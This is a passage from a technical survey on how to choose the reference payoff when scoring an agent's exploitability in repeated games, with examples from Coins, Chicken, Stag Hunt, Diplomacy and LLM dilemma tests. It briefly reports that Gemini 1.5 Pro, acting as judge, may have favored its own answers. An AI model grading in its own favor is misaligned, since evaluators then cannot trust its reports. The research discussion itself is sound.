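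The defectors were agents trained to maximize their own points, and they learned to grab every coin. Agents trained on the sum of both players' points learned to take only coins of their own color. Lerer and Peysakhovich combined the two policies into an agent that plays a version of tit-for-tat. It estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperative play. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

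Their measure is

Safety(*X*) = (payoff of *X* against a defector) − (payoff of a defector against a defector).

Two defectors earn 2 points each, so the reference payoff is 2. Two cooperators earn 68 each, which gives another possible reference:

| Agent | Points against a defector | Safety (reference 2) | Recomputed with reference 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | −56 | −58 | −124 |
| Defection | 2 | 0 | −66 |
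| Tit-for-tat agent | −14 | −16 | −82 |

Safety subtracts the reference from the agent's payoff, so it has the opposite sign to equilibrium-relative exploitability. The exploitability scores are 58, 0 and 16 with *R* = 2, and 124, 66 and 82 with *R* = 68. Under Safety, defection scores 0 by definition, however little two defectors earn. With the cooperative reference, defection loses nearly as much as the tit-for-tat agent.

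Defecting isn't the best response to every agent in this test. A partner of the tit-for-tat agent earns 32 by defecting and 65 by cooperating, so a self-interested partner with these two options would cooperate, and the tit-for-tat agent would earn 69. Partners of the other two agents earn more by defecting. If each agent faces whichever policy earns its partner more, the tit-for-tat agent's exploitability with *R* = 68 falls from 82 to −1, while the cooperator's stays at 124 and the defector's at 66. This moves the tit-for-tat agent from second place to first, which no change of reference could have done. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new learners against the fixed agents, those facing the tit-for-tat agent learned to cooperate.

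### When is mutual cooperation an equilibrium payoff?

An evaluator who uses 68 as *R* should check that some equilibrium of Coins gives that payoff. The players need memory, because an agent that sees only the current board cannot tell whether its partner just cheated. They also must not know exactly when the game ends. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents on games of random length, averaging 500 steps, and tested them on games of fixed length. Players who knew that length would have a reason to grab every coin near the end, and cooperation could unravel as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

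Finally, the punishment must outweigh the gain from cheating. In the theorem, this means that the partner's value from mutual cooperation must always exceed its value from mutual defection by more than the largest possible gain from one cheating move divided by the discount factor. If all these conditions hold, 68 is a reasonable estimate of an equilibrium payoff, though it comes from trained policies and not from a calculation. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so 2 is another possible equilibrium payoff.

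A payoff can be sustainable in theory even when the textbook strategy for sustaining it fails in practice. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a grim-trigger agent in Coins, and two copies of it earned only 2 points each. Cooperative players can take different routes to the same coin, but the agent treated any unexpected move as a defection and defected for the rest of the game. Their tit-for-tat agent responded to how much the partner gained from a move, and two copies of it earned 63 points each.

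Researchers also disagree about whether two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that they aren't, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, call the pair a Nash equilibrium. They are right if the players are patient, because tit-for-tat and always-cooperate earn the same against tit-for-tat and both are best replies. The pair fails the stricter test of subgame perfection, which requires strategies to be best replies even after a mistake. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting, and either would do better to forgive. Grim trigger passes the stricter test in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the cooperative payoff of 3 is an equilibrium payoff under both definitions.

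### The egalitarian bargaining solution

Mutual cooperation is a natural reference in a symmetric dilemma, but many games have no such obvious outcome. One candidate for these games is the **egalitarian bargaining solution**. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) defines a player's gain as its average payoff minus its security value. The solution maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains and breaks ties by maximizing the other player's gain. The resulting pair of payoffs is always unique and, by the folk theorem, is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. Each player gets 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.625 in Chicken, where the players toss a coin to decide who yields.

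The egalitarian solution can differ sharply from the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In one of Tossou and colleagues' games, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.8 and mutual defection gives each 0.3. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.8, while the cooperator gets 0.1 if it is the first player and 0 if it is the second. Under the egalitarian solution, the players take turns defecting alone and average a little over 0.92 each, which is better than mutual cooperation. The total is highest when the second player always defects and the first always cooperates, but the first player would then get less than its security value of 0.3. If both players must get at least their security values, the highest total comes from giving the first player 0.3 and the second about 1.59. The first player's *R* is therefore about three times as high under the egalitarian solution.

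The egalitarian solution compares gains across players, so it depends on payoff units. In the asymmetric concert game, it gives Row 2.44 and Column 1.78. If the evaluator multiplies Column's payoffs by 3, the solution gives Column only 1.33 in the original units.

### An adjustable standard of fairness

In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari build the choice of standard into the definition of exploitation. Their fairness value *V* is the average reward that the agent regards as acceptable. Suppose the opponent follows a fixed policy with limited memory. The definition applies if

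1. even the agent's best reply to that policy earns less than *V*, by more than a small margin, and
2. the opponent would earn more than its egalitarian payoff if the agent played its maximin strategy.

An algorithm is non-exploitable if no such opponent can average more than its egalitarian payoff against it in the long run.

Against an opponent in Chicken that always dares, the agent's best reply is to yield for a payoff of 0.25. Under the definition, this counts as being exploited if *V* is 0.625 but is acceptable if *V* is 0.25. *V* therefore works much like *R*. Every value from 0.25 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff of repeated Chicken, so the equilibrium concept alone does not determine which *V* is right. DiGiovanni and Tewari used the egalitarian payoff in their experiments.

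They also limit how long punishments can last, which narrows the set of usable references. If the agent can remember and punish a deviation for only *K* rounds, the opponent must earn more over *K* rounds than *K* times its security value plus its largest gain from one deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent can gain up to 2 by defecting on a cooperator, so its average must be above 1 + 2/*K*. With *K* = 4, the opponent needs more than 1.5, which limits the agent's average to just under 4 instead of 4.33. Mutual cooperation requires punishments of at least two rounds.

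### Lead and Follow Fairly

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), starts with the most ambitious target and lowers it when the opponent doesn't cooperate:

1. Learn a best response to the opponent, aiming for the payoff that a successful bully would get.
2. Act as the bully, by insisting on the enforceable arrangement that pays LAFF the most and punishing refusals.
3. Learn a best response again, now aiming for the egalitarian payoff.
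4. Insist on the egalitarian arrangement and punish departures from it.
5. Learn a best response once more, aiming for the security value.
6. Play the maximin strategy.

LAFF moves to the next step when its average reward falls below the target by more than a statistical allowance. To discourage bullies, it switches to the egalitarian arrangement if its rewards are too far below *V* while it is learning a best response, or if the opponent earns more than its egalitarian payoff while LAFF is playing the maximin strategy.

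Against the opponent that always dares, LAFF first learns to yield, then starts following the coin toss because 0.25 is below 0.625. It now yields half the time and crashes half the time. The opponent's average falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.625 it could get by accepting the coin toss. But LAFF's average also falls, from 0.25 to 0.125, so its exploitability against this opponent, relative to *R* = 0.625, rises from 0.375 to 0.5. The policy benefits LAFF only against opponents that respond to incentives, which will accept the coin toss and leave LAFF with 0.625.

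DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's total shortfall grows roughly in proportion to *T*^(2/3) at most, where *T* is the number of rounds. Its average shortfall therefore shrinks toward zero. They also prove that LAFF is non-exploitable if some egalitarian arrangement is enforceable. The shortfall is relative to a different standard for each kind of opponent:

| Opponent | Standard |
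|---|---|
| Fixed policy that lets LAFF earn at least *V* | The best reply's payoff |
| Learner that accepts any enforceable deal | The bully's payoff |
| Learner that insists on a fair deal | The egalitarian payoff |
| Unpredictable player that doesn't profit at LAFF's expense | The security value |

DiGiovanni and Tewari then ran a tournament of eight algorithms over 11 games, with rewards between 0 and 1. When each algorithm faced the opponent in the pool that did best against it, LAFF averaged 0.77 as the first player. Only Bully did better, with 0.91, but two copies of Bully earned just 0.48 and 0.44 against each other. The theory didn't carry over perfectly to games of 200,000 rounds, since in three of them LAFF kept falling further behind its standard against some opponents. They also acknowledge that a fixed *V* could stop LAFF from cooperating with agents that have a different but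 reasonable idea of fairness.

### Which equilibria repeated play reaches

The folk theorem doesn't predict which payoff in the range players will reach. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette studied this in a 2011 experiment in which people gained experience over many repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Cooperation sometimes became the norm, but only under conditions more favorable than those that make it an equilibrium, or even risk-dominant.

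To illustrate the difference between those two conditions, suppose each player chooses once between grim trigger and always-defect. With δ = 0.8, two grim-trigger players expect totals of 15 each and two defectors expect 5 each. If one player chooses each strategy, the grim-trigger player gets 4 and the defector gets 9. This is a Stag Hunt, with grim trigger as stag. Cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 upward but is risk-dominant only above 0.6. An evaluator who assumes that people will reach *R* = 3 whenever cooperation is an equilibrium will often be wrong.

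Learning algorithms can be worse than people at learning to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained simple agents that remembered one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a 95% chance of continuing after each round. These conditions were well within the range where people learn to cooperate, but the agents did so reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move in every round. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports a similar result for language models, which started out partly cooperative and drifted to mutual defection under standard reinforcement learning. The researchers then added a term to the training method to account for how each agent's moves affect the other's payoffs. Agents averaged 2.96 per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with this term and 1.0 without it. The learning rule thus determined whether agents playing the same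 game ended up near mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

Part of the explanation may be what learners try to minimize. No-regret algorithms keep ordinary regret small, but ordinary regret does not account for how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout therefore each have a regret of 2 per round, because defecting on a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* proposes a version of regret that includes the opponent's reactions, and under it the two players have almost no regret.

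Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four social dilemmas. The continuation probability was 0.8, which is high enough for full cooperation to be an equilibrium both when players keep the same partners and when they change partners every round but can see one another's records. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.59 with fixed partners. With changing partners, they averaged 0.23 or 0.32, depending on how much history they saw. When the researchers simulated a population that gradually shifted toward the more successful models, the average with fixed partners rose to 0.99.

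### Baselines in tests of language models

Some researchers compare play with backward induction, which makes sense if the models know how many rounds there are. Affonso's prompts announced ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Affonso describes steady cooperation as robust to endgame exploitation, but a payoff-based score depends on the reference payoff. A best responder to tit-for-tat cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, so tit-for-tat earns an average of 2.7 per round. Its exploitability is −1.7 with *R* = 1, the only equilibrium payoff when the number of rounds is known. Relative to mutual cooperation, it loses an average of 0.3 per round, all from the last round.

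Backward induction is the wrong benchmark if the models don't know how many rounds they will play. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected this error in their earlier work. They had scored cooperation in a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma against backward induction, but the prompts never gave the number of rounds. The corrected version reports cooperation rates of 89–95% with no equilibrium benchmark, since sustained cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players think the game is likely enough to continue. They also found that their software had recorded empty replies as defections, which affected 78% of one model's moves. An evaluator who used those records would have wrongly attributed the resulting payoffs to the model's strategy.

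Tewolde and colleagues use both defection and cooperation as fixed points of their scale instead of choosing between them. In all four of their dilemmas, the payoff from mutual defection is also each player's security value, so a score of 0.59 means that the models earned 59% of the possible gain over what they could have guaranteed themselves. The same result is an exploitability of −0.59 with mutual defection as the reference and 0.41 with full cooperation. However, the models played against other models rather than best responders. Tewolde and colleagues argue that performance in such games can only be measured relative to a population of agents.

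Other researchers use the population of opponents as the standard. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments and found that the cooperativeness of OpenAI's models was disastrous among hostile opponents. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) counts wins and score differences against classical strategies. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports raw payoffs and cooperation rates against tit-for-tat, a random player, a player that always cooperates and one that always defects.

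*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people over 100 rounds. With fixed partners, Llama earned 240 points, 28 more than the human average of 212 but 60 fewer than the 300 that Qwen earned through constant mutual cooperation. People whose partners kept changing averaged only 157, so a human baseline also depends on how the experimenters matched the players.

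A comparison with the other players' payoffs can be even less informative about an agent's own losses. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports such gaps for groups in which one model differs from the rest. In one of the games, El Farol, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if it isn't crowded. In one seat, a GPT agent among Claude agents averaged −0.33 and a Llama agent averaged −0.35. But the GPT agent finished 1.93 behind the others, while the Llama agent finished 1.22 ahead. Measured against the same *R*, their scores would differ by just 0.02.

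All three kinds of baseline fit the results of *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* for a repeated game about dividing items. Defectors in this game always demand everything, and they earn 82.5 each when paired with each other. Two of the specially trained agents earn 109.8 each.

| | Trained agent | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Earns against a defector | 82.0 | 68.3 |
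| Behind the defector by | 4.5 | 73.4 |
| Exploitability if *R* = 82.5 | 0.5 | 14.2 |
| Exploitability if *R* = 109.8 | 27.8 | 41.5 |

The paper describes the trained agent as very slightly exploited, based on the gap of 4.5 between the two players. The agent's loss is almost zero if the reference is mutual defection, but about a quarter of *R* if the reference is the trained agents' own cooperative payoff.

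## Can the choice be avoided or made harmless?

The trained agent in the item-dividing game lost 0.5 by one standard and 27.8 by another, and an evaluator could simply publish both numbers. In general, an evaluator who knows the lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs for the agent's role can report the whole interval of scores:

from (lowest equilibrium payoff − *a*) to (highest equilibrium payoff − *a*),

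where *a* is what the agent earned against the test opponent. If *a* is at least the highest equilibrium payoff, no reference makes the agent look exploited. If *a* is below the lowest, every reference does. Anywhere in between, the verdict depends on the reference.

In the asymmetric concert game, a column player that always plays B earns 1 against a best responder. Column's equilibrium payoffs are 0.67, 1 and 2, so this player's exploitability ranges from −0.33 to 1 depending on the reference equilibrium, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is exploitable. A column player that always plays S earns 2, so its exploitability ranges from −1.33 to 0, and no choice of equilibrium makes it look exploitable. Both intervals have the same width because changing the reference equilibrium shifts every column player's score by the same amount.

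Intervals are much less useful in repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with patient players, the interval for tit-for-tat runs from −2 to 1.33. An evaluator can use the interval to reach a firm verdict against an agent only if the agent earned less than 1, the security value, and that verdict doesn't require looking at any equilibrium.

Counting the equilibria on each side does not avoid the choice, because the result depends on how the evaluator lists the strategies. The Stag Hunt has two pure equilibria, one of which makes always-hare look exploited. If the evaluator lists hare twice for each player under different names, the same game has five pure equilibria, and still only one makes always-hare look exploited, so the share drops from a half to a fifth.

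### Rules that always return one equilibrium

Some rules always select a single equilibrium, which at least stops an evaluator from choosing the reference after seeing the scores. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, used such a rule to rate strategies. Their **payoff rating** is what a move earns on average at the selected equilibrium when the player makes that move:

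rating of *x* = the sum, over the others' moves *y*, of *u*(*x*, *y*) × (the probability of *y* given *x*).

They recommend coarse correlated equilibria, partly because these are easier to handle than Nash equilibria. The average of two coarse correlated equilibria is always another one, which is often not true of Nash equilibria, and this property guarantees that exactly one has maximum entropy. They recommend first finding the strictest equilibria, those at which a player loses the most by deviating, and then choosing the most random of them. In the symmetric concert game, this selects a fair coin toss between the two concerts. Row's rating is 3 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky, and the average of 2.5 could serve as *R*.

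In the Stag Hunt, the strictest equilibrium uses a shared signal that sends both hunters after the stag two-thirds of the time and after hares the rest of the time. Each gets 3.33 on average, and would get 2.67 by ignoring the signal and always making the same move. Other rules also return a single answer in this game:

| Rule | *R* | Score of always-hare against a best responder |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | 4 | 2 |
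| Strictest coarse correlated equilibrium | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Maximum-entropy coarse correlated equilibrium | 2.55 | 0.55 |
| Risk-dominant equilibrium | 2 | 0 |

Uniqueness alone can't justify a standard, since all five rules have it. The usual argument for maximum entropy is that it makes the fewest assumptions about how people play. That may be a good reason to use it when nothing else is known about the players, but it doesn't show that a hunter who earns less than 2.55 has lost anything.

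The strictest equilibrium also depends on payoff units if the evaluator applies the same tolerance for deviations to every player. In the asymmetric concert game, Column gets 1.33 in the strictest equilibrium. If the evaluator multiplies Column's payoffs by 3, Column gets 1.6 in the new strictest equilibrium, measured in the original units.

### Copies of the same move

Later work focused on duplicate moves, which are common when the "moves" are submitted agents or test questions. Maximum entropy spreads probability over every listed move, so a copied move gets too much. In the Stag Hunt, listing hare twice for both players lowers the payoff at the maximum-entropy coarse correlated equilibrium from 2.55 to 2.38.

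Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, solve this problem without selecting an equilibrium. They rate each move by how much a player would gain by switching to it, which is never more than zero at an equilibrium. The method works in rounds:

1. Find the joint play that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible.
2. Fix the gains that cannot go any lower.
3. Repeat with the remaining moves until every move has a rating.

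The gains are unique, even though several equilibria may produce them. Copying a move doesn't change the gains, because the copy only repeats a condition that the equilibrium already had to meet.

The drawback is that deviation ratings no longer show what a player should have earned. In the Stag Hunt, stag and hare are both rated −0.67. Like risk dominance, the ratings don't depend on any part of a player's payoff that is determined only by what the others do, so both moves would keep these ratings if hunting stag also damaged the other player's crops.

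*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) kept a Nash equilibrium as the basis of its ratings but changed how that equilibrium is selected. A standard method starts with players who choose at random and gradually makes them more responsive to payoffs until they reach an equilibrium. Suppose two hunters get 5 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and hunting hare always gives 2. Stag is the better choice if the partner hunts it with probability above 0.4. Players choosing at random hunt stag with probability 0.5, so the method leads to stag and *R* = 5. If hare is listed twice, that probability starts at one-third, so the method leads to hare and *R* = 2.

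Liu, Gemp and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with a version that treats moves with the same payoffs as one move. They tested it on 17 language models and 500 prompts, then added as many as 500 redundant prompts chosen to disadvantage Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model fell sharply under Elo, the rating system used in chess, but stayed first under the new ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, and the paper warns that it may have favored itself. The selected equilibrium was risk-dominant among 128 mixed equilibria of the game. If an evaluator took *R* from it, the objections to risk dominance as a standard for losses would therefore apply.

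One can also publish several rankings. Tewolde and colleagues report deviation ratings alongside each model's average payoff and its payoff after a simulated shift toward more successful models. In a public-goods game where players could sign contracts, Qwen3-30B ranked second of six models against an even mix of opponents but second-worst after the simulation. A single ranking would not have shown how much its success depended on the presence of weaker models.

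### Scores that need no reference

Another way to avoid choosing an equilibrium is to measure how much a deviator gains from a group of agents. *Welfare Diplomacy* did this with a version of Diplomacy that ends after a fixed number of years, has no single winner, and lets all players do well at once. Each year, players get a point for every supply center they control beyond their number of military units. Players therefore want to disband their units, but an undefended center is easy to take.

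The researchers had seven copies of a language-model agent play ten-year games, and reported two numbers. The first was the Nash welfare, which multiplies the seven players' average points per year. The second was exploitability, which they estimated by replacing one or two of the copies with exploiters:

exploitability = the highest, over the groups of exploiters tested, of the smallest gain by any member of the group,

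where a member's gain is its points as an exploiter minus the points the same seat earned when all seven players were ordinary agents. An exploiter began by playing like the GPT-4 agent. It switched to a policy trained for conquest in standard Diplomacy once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or after three years. When it had taken more than ten centers, or two years were left, it went back to playing peacefully and collected its points.

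GPT-4's agents had the highest welfare of any model's tested, but a single exploiter could take advantage of them and of other models' agents. The agents disarmed while their neighbors were plainly preparing to attack, and kept attributing peaceful motives to exploiters long after the fighting began. The measured gain was smaller with two exploiters than with one, because they had to divide the conquered centers and the score counts only the less successful exploiter. The estimates are rough because they come from five ordinary games per model and one game for each set of exploiters. A better exploiter might have gained more.

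The welfare score is essential because a deviation score of zero means only that a group is stable. On a simplified board with at least six players, the researchers proved that disbanding all units in the first year is an equilibrium, and so is waiting until the last year. Everyone is better off disbanding early, but exploitability is zero in both cases.

Even together, the two scores don't show what an individual player lost. In the asymmetric concert game, nobody can gain by deviating from BB or from SS, and both have a Nash welfare of 4. The two equilibria therefore have the same scores, although Column gets 1 at BB and 2 at SS. To say whether Column did badly at BB, an evaluator still has to decide what Column should have received.

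Researchers have since used the environment and the pairing of scores for other purposes. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses four-year games of Welfare Diplomacy as a testbed for machine translation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* made the two qualities a training goal, aiming for agents that achieve high collective welfare but stop cooperating when they see evidence that a partner is uncooperative. The Diplomacy agents had failed to stop cooperating with such partners.

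Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar extend the deviation score to groups. Their coalition exploitability is the largest average gain that any set of players could make by deviating together. Two hare hunters could each gain 2 by switching to stag together, so they score 2, while two stag hunters score 0. The hare hunters' score matches the one always-hare gets with the stag equilibrium as the reference, but computing it doesn't require choosing an equilibrium. In the paper's own Stag Hunt, standard learning algorithms settled on the worse equilibrium, while a method that minimizes coalition exploitability found the better one.

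Averaging the players' gains brings back the welfare function. In the asymmetric concert game, Row gains 2 and Column loses 1 if they switch from SS to BB. The average gain is 0.5, so SS scores 0.5, while BB scores 0. The measure relies on the assumption that Row could compensate Column, and it ranks BB above SS for the same reason that the sum of payoffs does. Multiplying Column's payoffs by 3 would again reverse the ranking. Some games also have no outcome with a score of zero. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest possible score is 0.1, achieved by a coin toss that decides who cooperates and who defects.

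### Agreeing on the reference in advance

An evaluator who announces the reference before testing can't be accused of picking it to suit the results. Developers might go further and agree on a welfare function for their agents to pursue, so that everyone builds and tests to the same standard. That would narrow the choice of reference but might not settle it, because many different equilibria can maximize the same welfare function.

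Suppose two companies agree that their agents should share the gains equally in repeated Chicken by taking turns to dare. Each company trains its agent separately, and both agents happen to learn to dare in odd-numbered rounds. When they meet, they crash in every odd round and both yield in every even one, so each averages 0.25 instead of the 0.625 it would have got from taking turns. The agreement was enough for the evaluator to set *R*, which is 0.625 in the long run whichever player goes first. But the agents also needed to agree on who goes first, and because they hadn't, each scores 0.375 (0.625 − 0.25). If they have also learned to punish cheating, each may treat the other as a cheat and do even worse.

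Companies might avoid the problem entirely by coordinating on the details, for example by deploying one shared agent. But they may have good reasons to keep their agents separate, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. They may also be able to agree on only a few things, perhaps a bargaining procedure for the most important encounters.

A more basic objection is that the agents' main problem is uncertainty about who their partner is. On this view, developers should build agents that cope with unfamiliar partners and worry less about equilibria. In the Chicken example, one agent would only need to notice the pattern and move its turn to the even rounds. This is a good argument for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, but it doesn't make agreement pointless. An adaptable agent still needs some idea of which arrangements to accept, and two adaptable agents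 could keep switching at the same time. It seems sensible to agree where possible and to prepare for the agreement to fail.

Agents may also start from different beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens to do 10 points of damage unless another hands over 3. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat, and gives in only if it thinks the probability of commitment is above 0.3. The standard equilibrium concept for such games assumes that both sides start with the same probability. If both start at 0.5, the target gives in, and its *R* is −3. If both start at 0.2, a committed threatener expects a refusal and makes no threat, so *R* is 0.

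But suppose the threatener has a starting belief of 0.5 and assumes the target does too, when the target's is actually 0.2. The target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 10. The target's exploitability is 7 or 10, depending on whose beliefs the evaluator uses to find the equilibrium. An agreed reference for a game with private information therefore has to include the starting beliefs.

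### References that nobody can compute

People can agree on a rule for choosing an equilibrium and still be unable to apply it. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002) that it is NP-hard, even for symmetric two-player games, to determine whether a game has an equilibrium where a given player's payoff, or the players' total payoff, reaches a given amount. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel had proved several results of this kind in 1989.

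The proof turns a logical formula into a game. If some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula, the game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 1. The only other kind of equilibrium always exists, and in it both players make a safe move and get 0. An agent that always makes the safe move gets 0 against a best responder, who also makes the safe move. With the welfare-maximizing equilibrium as the reference, the agent's exploitability is therefore 1 if the formula can be satisfied and 0 if it can't. Scoring even this simple agent requires the evaluator to determine whether the formula can be satisfied, a problem that probably has no efficient general solution.

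A small change to the game shows that the worst equilibrium is equally hard to find. Each player now loses 2 points whenever the other makes any move except the safe one. Players can't influence this penalty by changing their own move, so the equilibria stay the same. But the equilibrium that paid 1 now pays −1, and determining whether the lowest equilibrium payoff is 0 or −1 again requires solving the formula. Both ends of the interval of scores can therefore be infeasible to compute.

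Harsanyi and Selten's theory has a similar problem. Their tracing procedure starts from a simple game, in which each player's initial beliefs about the others make one move clearly best. It then gradually blends in the real game and follows the equilibrium as the payoffs change:

blended game = (1 − *t*) × simple game + *t* × real game, as *t* goes from 0 to 1.

*The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that finding the equilibrium at the end of this path is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. Such problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder. The path can double back many times, and there is no obvious shortcut for confirming where it ends. A reader may therefore have no practical way to check that a published reference is the equilibrium the procedure selects,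 although it is easy to check that it is an equilibrium.

These results describe the hardest cases. The equilibria of a two-by-two game can be listed by hand, and most games in tests of language models are about that small. For larger payoff tables, linear programming can find the correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, because the equilibria of each type form a convex set. This becomes impractical in some games with many players because writing out the full table would take too long. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar give a method for such games whose running time depends mainly on how complex the network of influences among the players is.

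### What a reader needs to recompute a score

The most useful number to publish is the agent's payoff before the evaluator subtracts it from anything. A reader who has it can apply any other reference. The rest of the report should make clear what that payoff means and where *R* came from:

- The payoffs for every role and their units, the number of rounds or the chance of another round, and everything the agent was told, including the labels and order of the moves.
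- The agent's average payoff in each role, without rescaling and without setting negative scores to zero, along with the number of games and the uncertainty.
- The test opponent's goal, how the evaluator found its strategy, how it breaks ties and how much it values future rounds. If a search for a hostile opponent was incomplete, the score may be too low.
- The reference payoff for each role, the strategies that produce it, and the reason for choosing that equilibrium.
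- The kind of equilibrium, whether mixed equilibria count, and how large a gain from deviating the evaluator tolerated.
- The other equilibrium payoffs for the role, or at least the security value if the evaluator couldn't find them all.

If welfare selects the reference equilibrium, naming the welfare function may not be enough to show how it was calculated. *Welfare Diplomacy* multiplies the players' points as they are, while Cobben and colleagues first subtract each player's lowest payoff in the game, and both call the result Nash welfare. If the agent played with partners instead of a test opponent, the report should say whether they were copies of it. Cobben and colleagues found that scores were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other, mostly at the expense of the most cooperative models.

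Most of this fits in a few lines for the column player that always plays B. In a single round of the asymmetric concert game, the agent earned 1 against an exact best responder. Before the test, the evaluator chose SS as the reference because it has the highest minimum payoff of the three Nash equilibria, so *R* is 2 and the agent's exploitability is 1. Column's payoffs in the other two equilibria are 0.67 and 1. A reader who would rather maximize the sum of payoffs can use BB, where Column earns 1, and get a score of 0.
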